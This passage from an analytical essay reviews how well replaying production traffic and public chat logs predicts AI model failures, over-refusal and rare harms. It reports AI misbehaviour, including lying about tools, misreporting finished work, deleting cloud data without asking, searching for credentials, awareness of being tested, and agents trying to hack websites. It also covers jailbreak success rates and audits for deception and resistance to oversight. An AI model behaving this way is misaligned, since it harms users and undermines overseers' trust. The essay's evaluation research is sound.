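| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 → 12.3 | 7.3 → 7.9 | 0.9 → 3.4 |
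| Help with violent crime | 24.9 → 15.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | 2.1 → 2.9 (wrong) |

Replay got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). But three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where no model failed any prompt. A test with no failures can't show an improvement, and this one also missed two increases. Without extremism, Replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7, and the whole difference comes from help with violent crime.

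Replay's success on extremism is also fragile. It predicted that GPT-5.4's rate would rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, a difference of about one flagged reply in a replay of about 200,000 conversations.

Replay correctly predicted the direction of 20 of the 27 changes, and Challenging Prompts 16. On the 14 smaller changes, Challenging Prompts did slightly better, with 9 correct against 8 for replay. Some of these changes, such as a rise in graphic violence from 11.3 to 11.4 per 100,000, were so small that their direction hardly matters.

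The 92% figure pools 13 large changes from three releases. Williams and colleagues present it as a result of the GPT-5.4 study in a forum version of their paper, but only four of the changes come from that release, and the other nine are retrospective. Replay got all four right, while Challenging Prompts got two right.

For example, replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would produce hateful content more often. It predicted a rise by a factor of 1.8, and the rate in production rose by a factor of 2.2. The Challenging Prompts score also got worse, so either test would have been enough to warn OpenAI before release.

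Both methods predicted that GPT-5.2 would produce sexual content less often, replay by about a third and Challenging Prompts by about 40%, but the production rate rose by two thirds. A change in users' requests may partly explain the error. A later replay of GPT-5.2, run as the baseline for the GPT-5.4 comparison, gave 100.3 cases per 100,000, compared with 37.8 in the earlier replay. If the later replay used GPT-5.2's own traffic, as seems likely, the same model produced sexual content over two and a half times as often in the newer conversations. Neither method could have predicted this increase, because both used older prompts.

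### Selected prompts are not synthetic prompts

The Challenging Prompts are selected production prompts typed by real users, so natural wording can't explain why replay did better. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, a news report, describes replay as using real conversations "instead of synthetic test questions" and gives the Challenging Prompts' 54% as the score of "standard tests". This makes the results look like a comparison between real and synthetic prompts.

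The important difference between the tests is how their prompts were selected. OpenAI chose the Challenging Prompts because earlier models had handled them badly, while replay samples conversations at random. The comparison therefore supports representative sampling, as Brunswik recommended, but does not show whether synthetic prompts would have done better or worse than either method.

Williams and colleagues treat the Challenging Prompts as a strong example of a traditional test because they expect real prompts to predict at least about as well as invented ones. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. While the same four models remain available, someone could test it by running XSTest, HarmBench and similar benchmarks on them and counting how many of the 27 published changes each benchmark predicts correctly.

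Selection can also mislead because a few prompts of one kind can greatly change the score on a small set, even if users rarely send such prompts. GPT-5.5 seemed to do worse than GPT-5.4 on the Challenging Prompts for hate, scoring 86.8% instead of 94.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, attributes the lower score to requests for translations of hateful text, which OpenAI's rules allow.

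### Forecasting rates and assuming no change

Forecasting how often a behavior will occur is harder than forecasting whether its rate will rise or fall. OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that predicted rates missed actual rates by a median factor of 1.5. Across the 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

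As with the laboratory and field effects, a wide range inflates this correlation, because some categories are over 100 times as common as others. The published rates for GPT-5.4 make it possible to check this:

| Forecast for GPT-5.4, 20 categories | Correlation with actual rates | Median factor error | Largest factor error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.88 | 1.5 | 21 |
| Same rates as GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 1.5 | 5 |

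By these measures, replaying 200,000 conversations was no better overall than copying down the previous model's rates. H1 failed for similar reasons, although the preregistered test used a different measure. For each category, the loss was

−[k ln p + (1 − k) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate and k is the actual one. An error by a given factor costs more in a common category than in a rare one, so a few common categories dominated the result. Replay did much worse than the no-change assumption on fabricated facts, forecasting 127.2 per 100,000 when the actual rate was 322.3 and GPT-5.2's had been 267.7. It did much better on lying about tools, forecasting 198.2 when the actual rate was 206.8 and the old one only 65.0. These two differences almost cancelled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining gap. If the study had left out fabricated facts, replay would have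 come out ahead on average. If it had left out lying about tools, replay would have looked far worse.

In the GPT-5.5 report, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from conversations was causing false positives in the fabricated-facts category.

Replay was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The comparison on large changes is biased toward replay, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong in those categories, and the developer can't know in advance which they will be. Still, a developer who assumes no change will never be warned of one, whereas replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple.

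A developer could instead forecast a new model's rate by multiplying the old model's actual production rate by the relative change between the two models in replay. For harassment, replay gave 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.2's actual rate was 56.0, so the forecast becomes 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 ≈ 54.4. This is much closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5 was, though it still wrongly predicts a slight decrease. Across all nine disallowed-content categories in the comparison, this method reduces the median factor error from 1.5 to about 1.25. But it is easy to find an improvement once the outcomes are known, so the method needs testing on another release.

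The researchers had to convert scores on the Challenging Prompts into production rates. For each category, they fitted a line to the scores and production rates of the three earlier models, then used it to forecast GPT-5.4's rate. Three points are very few to fit a line to, and the forecast for non-violent crime was far too low. GPT-5.4 failed none of those prompts, so the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. Replay had the lower loss in six of the nine categories, though a better conversion might have narrowed the gap.

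### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different requests, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of the live product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own traffic once it was in use. Their comparisons amount to splitting the error of each forecast into two parts:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

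The left-hand bracket compares the same model's answers to old and new conversations under the same conditions, so any difference comes from the change in traffic. The right-hand bracket compares a replay of GPT-5.4's traffic with what GPT-5.4 actually did, so any difference comes from the replay. These two differences can cancel out, so an accurate forecast may be partly due to luck.

The largest errors came mostly from the replay. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would still have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. If changed traffic accounts for a factor of at most 2.5, the replay accounts for a factor of at least 8.

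Anyone relying on this forecast would have thought the problem had almost disappeared, because it predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2. In fact, the rate tripled. Williams and colleagues suspect that such errors arose mainly because their replay generated responses through a different system from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. If they are right, such errors are easier to fix than ones caused by changes in what users ask, which engineers can't know in advance.

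Before release, a developer can measure how much forecast error comes from the replay itself by replaying the current model on its own traffic and comparing the resulting rates with the known production rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does this with GPT-5.5. The replayed rates were off by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. Most of the errors for disallowed content were small enough to be due to chance, but several of the errors for misaligned behavior were too large for that.

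The timing of the sample also matters. For a typical category, misbehavior rates varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI's updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues drew prefixes from a long period to get a broad sample, but now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

### Simulating an agent's tools

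Replay is much harder when the model is an agent that runs commands, edits files and sends network requests. The original files may no longer exist, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the result of each action.

The researchers tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge saw a real continuation of a task and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. When the tool simulator had no extra help, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some network services. With all of these, the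 judge picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, very close to the ideal of 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

The original record probably helps most when the new model does roughly what the old one did, because the simulator can then copy the real results. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the record is less useful when the new model does something very different. A new kind of misbehavior is likely to be one of those cases, so an average win rate near 50% could hide poor realism in the cases that matter most.

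OpenAI has since used simulated tools to compare models before release. A replay suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, would do things users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored how staff actually used the model. This is the best evidence so far that replay can forecast how agents behave, though it comes from a brief report of one comparison.

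OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks that, unlike the replay for the previous model, showed a decrease in serious misbehavior. A monitor flagged it in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, although it flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so the simulation doesn't explain the whole gap. The reduction in serious flags was also similar on tasks where neither model had shown such awareness. Still, we can't assume that replays of agent tasks will match real traffic on test awareness as closely as replays of ChatGPT conversations did.

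### Forecasts that nobody has checked

Replay's main attraction is that anyone with the logs can check a forecast after release. So far, OpenAI has published a full check of only one set of forecasts made without seeing the outcomes, those for GPT-5.4. In April 2026, it also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but called the method experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By July, it had changed the replay too much to compare those forecasts fairly with production, and it promised to prioritize such checks.

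In April, OpenAI forecast that about 56 in 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5 would violate its harassment policy. In July, its forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 in 100,000. The July replay found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so this roughly sixfold drop must come mostly from changes in the measurement or the traffic.

In July, OpenAI reported that Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer harmful responses about mental health. It called a change significant if p was below 0.1, without correcting for the number of categories tested. Among ten categories with no real change, on average one would pass this threshold by chance.

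No one outside OpenAI appears to have replicated the forecasting study, which would require another company's private logs. The closest outside practice is at the digital bank Nubank. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank tests customer service agents in simulated conversations, with invented tool results, before customers use them. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and Nubank has used them to catch failed tool calls and a badly configured server. But it uses the simulations to screen out faulty versions and relies on live evaluation to decide what to release. Its experience is therefore evidence that simulation can find faults, but not that it can forecast how often they will occur.

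Outside criticism is also scarce. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the shift from challenging prompts to production traffic, because for most disallowed content what matters is how a model typically behaves. That is a fair reason to prefer production traffic, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate. Other developers could help test their accuracy by publishing forecasts for their own models, along with the rates they find after release.

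### The practitioners missing from the sample

The ChatGPT replays leave out much of the professional use that a hospital or a security team would care about. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (which companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software), Codex, temporary chats and any conversation with a file attached. If a security analyst uploaded a server log through an employer's Enterprise account, either the file or the account type would be enough to exclude the conversation.

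None of the 20 categories covers over-refusal. The closest is "confirmation hacking", in which the model asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors, but that result comes from targeted tests, not a replay. So even with a perfect forecast in all 20 categories, a defender would not know how often the new model will refuse to help.

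The method could also measure refusals, and a hospital could run its own replay. It could draw past messages from its staff's conversations, send each prefix to the models it is considering, and count the refusals. This would take far fewer conversations than OpenAI needed. If a model refused 12% of requests, roughly the rate in the cyber defense competition, 1,000 randomly drawn prefixes would be enough to estimate that rate to within about two percentage points. The hospital would also know more than OpenAI about who sent each message and why.

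Such a replay should go through the same product and type of account that staff will use. OpenAI's replays for its safety reports test the model without its surrounding filters, so they are likely to overestimate how much disallowed content reaches users, as OpenAI points out. They would underestimate refusals, because filters and automatic switches to other models caused almost all of the refusals that Saebo and colleagues recorded from closed models.

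Past refusals can also skew the log. If the old model kept refusing questions about stolen passwords, some analysts will have stopped asking them, and others will have learned wordings that get answers. Replaying those conversations would therefore underestimate how often the new model would refuse if staff asked for everything they needed. The hospital could reduce this problem by asking staff which requests they no longer send to the chatbot. It would have to test these requests separately, because nobody would know how often staff would otherwise have sent them.

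## What public chat logs let outsiders measure

OpenAI can replay ChatGPT conversations, and a hospital could replay those of its own staff. Most academics and independent testers lack this access, so they rely on a few published collections of real conversations. The prompts in these collections are mostly naturalistic, but they come from people who used free research websites and agreed to let others publish their messages.

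### Where the conversations came from

One of the earliest collections came from a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labeled 10,166 messages, most of them from two weeks in spring 2023, and found that 7.1% were toxic. Existing tools for detecting toxic text, trained mostly on social media posts, did badly on these messages. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7% of the toxic ones. A small model trained on half of ToxicChat caught 68.7%, while the same model trained on six older collections caught 37.2%. Lin and colleagues point out that chatbot users ask for things, unlike social media users, who state their views, so a toxic request can look friendly.

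In *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published a million conversations from the same demo and from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. The other large log, WildChat, contains conversations with free chatbots on Hugging Face that ran on OpenAI's models. *WildChat* (2024) describes the first million, and a later release added more.

| | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
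|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to August 2023 | April 2023 to May 2024, later extended to July 2025 |
| Models | 25, with Vicuna-13B in about half of the conversations | OpenAI's only |
| Account needed | No | No |
| Consent | Accepting the site's terms of use | Explicit opt-in |
| Conversations flagged as toxic | Included | Only in a version with restricted access |

Many people in LMSYS-Chat-1M were trying out the models rather than using them for a task. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, with adversarial and explicit prompts concentrated near the start. Zheng and colleagues also found groups of near-identical prompts that scripts had probably submitted in bulk. Such prompts are real in that nobody wrote them for a benchmark, but a person testing a chatbot for fun may write much as a researcher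 would.

WildChat is closer to ordinary use, but its public version is filtered for toxicity. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) counts nearly 4.7 million conversations in the extended collection, while the public version has about 3.2 million. The filter seems to have removed almost a third of the conversations, including many that would help researchers study how models comply with harmful requests.

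### Who uses a free chatbot without an account

Free access without a login may attract unusual users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests these could include people with low incomes, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people looking for explicit or prohibited content. The consent form probably also kept some people away. A nurse with a question about a patient, or an analyst trying to trace a stolen password, would have good reason not to ask a chatbot that publishes its logs.

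*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The table shows how the share of conversations with each purpose changed over the study periods, which ended in August 2024 for WildChat and September 2024 for Copilot.

| Purpose | Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 62.4% → 49.2% | 32.2% → 16.6% |
| Researching a topic | 12.7% → 19.2% | 22.7% → 11.3% |
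| Generating text | 6.1% → 11.6% | 22.8% → 55.3% |

By the end, WildChat users were asking for text almost five times as often as Copilot users. Copilot is an imperfect baseline because people using a search engine's chatbot tend to look things up. But WildChat users also resembled Copilot's most active users more than its occasional ones, and Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat does not represent typical use.

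One study excluded WildChat conversations from September 2024 onward because the later data contained so many automated requests, such as thousands of translations using one template. A random sample of the whole dataset will therefore contain mostly prompts from people for some months and mostly automated prompts for others.

According to *Bowling with ChatGPT*, nearly 95% of WildChat's users had only one conversation. This can be consistent with the finding that they resemble very active users, because WildChat identifies users by their internet addresses and so counts a person whose address changes as several people. Someone who uses WildChat only once may also use ChatGPT every day.

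Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, classified most of WildChat's 37,845 Australian conversations as work-related. But they counted academic and other productivity-oriented requests as work, so a student's essay would count. The log doesn't record users' occupations, so researchers can't identify practitioners unless their messages reveal what they do.

### Testing WildChat against private traffic

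Despite these problems, WildChat might be good enough to forecast how a model behaves in a product. OpenAI could test this because it had private ChatGPT data. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each generate a new final reply for each of 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior with those in ChatGPT.

Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. If replaying WildChat produced 20 cases per 100,000 replies, an average error would mean the true rate was about 8 or 49 per 100,000. For the same result from recent ChatGPT conversations, it would be about 11 or 35. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time.

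OpenAI's companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), added two older models, o3 and GPT-5, and covered 19 categories of misbehavior. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.65, and 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate.

The paper and the post give different numbers for similar quantities. For example, when the LLM judge couldn't see the model's reasoning, as is usual for outside researchers, the average error for misaligned behavior rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the paper and from 3.6 to 4.0 in the post. A footnote in the post attributes such differences to the additional models, which suggests that WildChat predicted the behavior of o3 and GPT-5 less well than that of the newer models.

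Adding the older models seems to have helped with ranking. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models on each behavior, once using WildChat data and once using production data, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. That corresponds to ordering roughly 70% of pairs correctly, somewhat better than the paper's 63.9%. The older models may simply have differed more from the rest, which would make those pairs easier to order.

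Predictions from WildChat were least accurate for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents, such as lying about tools and misreporting finished work. They report errors about 37 times larger there than in the other categories. A typical prediction can't be that far off, because 95% of predictions fall within a factor of 11. A factor error is never below 1, so an error 37 times larger would be at least a factor of 37. A few very large errors probably account for most of the average. It is still believable that WildChat predicts these categories less well, because its conversations rarely involve tools. About 67% of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

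This is good evidence that outsiders can roughly estimate how common ordinary chat failures are in OpenAI's models. Whether this holds for other companies' models is unknown, because WildChat's conversations contain ChatGPT's earlier replies, and only OpenAI has published such a comparison. Neither document covers over-refusal. A researcher can count how often a model refuses WildChat prompts, but nobody appears to have checked that figure against refusals in a live product.

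### Nearly the same ranking as a synthetic audit

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published chart of scores from Petri, the auditing tool in which one model invents the whole conversation. The two rankings of these 11 models had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

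This is the strongest evidence so far that a synthetic test can rank models as natural prompts do. The agreement is unexpected because Petri stages elaborate situations meant to bring out deception or resistance to oversight, while many WildChat users just want help with text.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the WildChat and Petri results, but don't know which is right. Models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well in dangerous situations, in which case testing on WildChat would be an inexpensive way to estimate both. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up or handling refusals badly. The agreement would then be little evidence of how well either test measures the rare behavior Petri was built to find. Researchers could test this by recalculating Petri's ranking from its scores for deception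 and resistance to oversight alone.

Progress over time could also explain part of the agreement. The scores from both methods followed similar trends, and if newer models generally do better, two different tests will produce similar rankings. A stricter test would compare only models released within a few months of each other. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer the names of some models in the Petri chart from their release dates.

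GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, judged the WildChat replies and might have favored models trained to follow OpenAI's rules. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the judging with o3 and got almost the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. The match with Petri's ranking is stronger evidence against this bias, because Petri comes from Anthropic. If GPT-5.4 had strongly favored OpenAI's models, its ranking should have differed more from Petri's, unless Petri had a similar bias.

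An older comparison shows that tests easily agree when the models are very different. Zheng and colleagues picked 50 jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) from LMSYS-Chat-1M and ran them on six models. Their paper also reports how often OpenAI's moderation tool flagged users' messages and models' replies in the log itself.

| Model | Selected jailbreaks that worked | Conversations with a flagged reply, per 100 with a flagged user message |
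|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B | 74% | 69 |
| Vicuna-13B | 66% | 85 |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 30 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 54 |
| Claude 2 | 18% | 23 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 16% | 6 |

The last column is only a rough success rate, because different people used each model and a reply could be flagged without a flagged message from the user. Even so, a test with 50 selected production prompts ranked the models in nearly the same order as the log. But Alpaca and Vicuna had little or no safety training, so almost any test would have put them at the bottom.

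By contrast, when Anthropic measured wrong refusals in its four Claude 3 and 3.5 models, the models ranked in nearly opposite orders on XSTest and WildChat prompts. That test compared closely related models on a single behavior, while the Petri comparison covered overall behavior in models from several companies. The difference resembles the pattern in Mitchell's data, where large laboratory effects usually kept their direction in the field and small ones often didn't. A synthetic audit may therefore be a reasonable way to sort good models from bad ones, but a poor way for a hospital to find out which of two recent models will refuse its staff less often.

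### What real requests contain

Besides supplying prompts for replays, logs show what people ask. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 1.7 million WildChat prompts and found 14,727 about digital security or privacy, just under 1%. Earlier tests of chatbots' security advice used misconceptions and common questions that experts had written down.

Kim and colleagues read 450 of the prompts closely, 50 from each of nine subjects. A third asked for general knowledge, and many of those were multiple-choice questions that users had apparently copied from exams. Another 49 concerned what the researchers call incident response, but this mostly meant appealing against a ban from a social media platform. Eighteen were about countering fraud, and some of these wanted a reply that would waste a scammer's time. Others asked the chatbot for its own API key,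 a kind of password for software. (These numbers don't show how common each kind is in WildChat, because the researchers took equal numbers from common and rare subjects.)

A test author might miss, for example, a request for a reply to a scammer. The user wanted the model to pose as a gullible victim and write a deceptive message for a defensive purpose. Other users stated a purpose that may not have been true. One told the model it was a security consultant and asked for 100 ways to exploit the Chrome browser, "so we can review and fix them".

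Kim and colleagues then tested five models on 270 requests for advice. GPT-5.5 gave good answers to 98% of them and Llama 4 to 47%. Although the prompts were real, some of the scoring still involved similar judgment calls. The scoring instructions counted it as a failure if a model helped a user get around a ban or unblock websites on a school computer. Among ten of Llama 4's answers, one judge found three such failures, another found five, and a third found one.

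The sample also leaves out most of what a security team might paste in. Kim and colleagues removed prompts longer than 7,000 characters after finding no security questions among the longest ones they checked. That cutoff was reasonable for WildChat, but it would have excluded a long server log from an actual break-in. Neither the ban appeals nor the scam replies resemble what Hugging Face staff needed when attackers got into the company's systems.

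*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to classify 100,000 English WildChat conversations. Claude labeled 63% of them as containing a failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Common examples were confident wrong answers and plausible replies to questions the user hadn't meant to ask.

The 79% partly reflects how short many of the conversations were. In 63% of them, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to complain. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%. The most common type of failure was the "walkaway", in which the user leaves abruptly, but a user who leaves may have got what they needed.

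Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 single-message requests from the log. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, though Opus 4.6 judged its own answers as well as others. How often the models had to guess is more informative for test design. The original models went ahead without asking for clarification in 39.5% of cases where the annotators thought this was a problem worth noting, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still did so in 21.7%. People who write test prompts know what they want to ask and usually say it, so their tests seldom require a model to guess.

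The study says nothing about refusals, because Potts and Sudhof excluded conversations that began with one.

### What refusals do to the log

*RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"; Kireyev, 2026) examines what users do after a model refuses a request. People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies, so simply comparing refused and answered users would be misleading. Kireyev instead compares users who sent nearly the same prompt, since a model may refuse some of them and answer others largely by chance. In one case, two conversations with Vicuna opened with an identical request for a violent gangster's speech. The user who was refused left, while the one who got an answer continued.

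The quantity Kireyev estimates is

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

Here T is 1 if the model's first reply was a refusal. Y(1) is whether the user writes again after a refusal, and Y(0) is whether the same user would have written again after an answer. Nobody observes both, so Kireyev estimates Y(0) from similar prompts that the model answered. A τ of −0.10 means refusals reduced the share of refused users who wrote again by ten percentage points.

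The study covered 15 models in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Some appeared in more than one set of conversations, giving 19 combinations of model and set, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. Refusals reduced continued use by 3 to 17 points in seven of these 13 and had no clear effect in the other six. The table shows some of the results, all for requests with at least a slight sign of risk.

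| Model and conversations | Effect of a refusal, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | −17.4 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | −13.4 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | −9.8 |
| GPT-4o, general sample | −7.6 |
| GPT-4o, extra risky requests | −2.9 |
| Koala-13B | −3.1 (not clearly different from zero) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, extra risky requests | +8.2 (not clearly different from zero) |

The adjustment matters a great deal for some models. For Koala, the gap between refused and answered users shrank from 21 points to 3 once Kireyev compared similar prompts. The two GPT-4o results show that the effect of a refusal also depends on the user.

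The GPT-3.5 result comes from unusually persistent users. After a refusal, 41% of their next messages were empty, which made the model try again and often produce the content it had just refused. Of the non-empty messages, 78% repeated or escalated the request. Kireyev's measure counts all these messages as continued use, so it may understate how much refusals bother people, since refused users have a reason to write again that satisfied users don't.

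The coin-flip comparison could still fail if small differences in wording affected both the model's reply and the user's patience. It also works poorly for the most cautious models. Llama-2-13B-chat refused 68% of the risky requests, so it had answered too few similar prompts to compare with the refused ones. Kireyev warns against applying the numbers to ordinary products, because users of both sites tend to be enthusiasts and testers.

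If refusals make some users leave, the questions they would have asked next never enter the log. People may also learn to stop making requests that fail, so public logs may have the same gap as a hospital's own logs, but the study did not test this. Persistent users, by contrast, are overrepresented, because an analyst who rewords a refused question five times contributes as many prompts as five analysts who ask once and give up. Testers could reduce this overrepresentation by sampling users first and then one message from each.

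To check whether people stop asking after a refusal, researchers need to follow the same person over time. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers, and WildChat has only IP addresses. The newer *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and two other services, but only ones that users chose to share through public links. Few people would share a conversation in which a chatbot refused to help them with a break-in at work. The collection behind *Bowling with ChatGPT* is more promising because it contains users' own chat histories, which they obtained under European data protection law. With enough histories from nurses or security staff, researchers could see whether a refusal in March was followed by fewer such requests in April.

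## Rare and severe failures, and the case for synthetic prompts

Logs and replays work best for failures that happen fairly often. In a random sample of conversations, most people are asking for help with emails, homework and code. A model that handles all of these requests well could still very occasionally help someone plan a killing. The best argument for synthetic prompts is that testers can aim them at such failures instead of waiting for one to turn up.

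By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 30 million randomly drawn conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. That is over 20 times as many as OpenAI used in its whole forecasting study. Yet a service with a billion conversations a day would have about 100 such failures daily. If the failure arises only in a recognizable 0.1% of traffic, such as conversations about poisons, it occurs once in 10,000 of those conversations, and the evaluator needs only about 30,000 of them for the same chance of seeing it.

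Measuring a failure rate takes many more samples than finding one failure. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million samples, whereas 300,000 would probably include at least one failure. But failures can cluster. In one template for school math problems, the value 2/7 appeared in 82% of one model's failures. Kim and colleagues learned where failures clustered, sampled more heavily there and corrected for the uneven sampling, which reduced the number of runs they needed by a factor of up to 156. They knew every value their templates could take, but nobody has such a list for users' requests.

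### Sampling risky requests more heavily

Stratified sampling divides traffic into groups, or strata, and samples some more heavily than others. To get the overall failure rate, the tester weights each stratum by its share of traffic:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Here w is a stratum's share of traffic, and the p with the same subscript is the failure rate within that stratum. In the invented example below, a classifier has sorted a service's messages by risk, and testers have replayed 100,000 of them with a new model.

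| Risk | Share of traffic | Replies tested | Failures | Failure rate | Contribution per million replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.1% | 30,000 | 30 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Medium | 2% | 20,000 | 2 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Low | 97.9% | 50,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The estimate is 3 failures per million replies. Dividing the 32 failures by 100,000 would give 320 per million, which is too high because almost a third of the tested messages were high-risk, compared with one in 1,000 in real traffic.

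The estimate is least certain in the last row, because zero failures in 50,000 replies is compatible with a rate of 60 per million among low-risk messages. The true total could therefore be about 20 times the estimate. The earlier calculation, in which 30,000 samples were enough, avoids this problem only by assuming that the failure never happens outside the recognizable part of traffic, which isn't always a safe assumption. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI agents that tried to hack government websites while working on ordinary data retrieval tasks.

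*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that an inaccurate classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people still decide whether each sampled item breaks the rules. However, an unbiased estimate is only right on average over many samples. If the classifier puts most of the failures in the low-risk group, a typical sample will miss them and give an estimate too low, while an occasional sample will catch one and give an estimate far too high.

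*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that Pinterest has used every day for over a year to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection depends on its number of views and on a risk score, and the analysis corrects for the unequal chances. Using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Every item keeps at least a small chance of selection, because no correction can make up for items that the sample could never include.

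Dobi and colleagues also show why labelling errors matter so much for rare events. If 0.1% of content breaks the rules and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flagged items are mistakes. Weighting can make this worse. In the invented example, one false alarm among the 50,000 low-risk replies would raise the estimate from 3 to about 23 per million. A person should therefore check any failure that an LLM judge reports in a heavily weighted stratum.

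The weighted sum can also be wrong even if every label is correct. If high-risk messages make up 1% of a security company's traffic instead of 0.1%, they contribute 10 failures per million, not 1. A kind of request missing from the log has a share of zero, so it adds nothing to the estimate, however badly the model handles it. If such requests made up one message in 100,000 after release, and the model failed on 20% of them, they would add 2 failures per million to an estimate of 3.

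### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Failures can be rare even on a single request, because a model may refuse it thousands of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small open models the 313 requests from StrongREJECT, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

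| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

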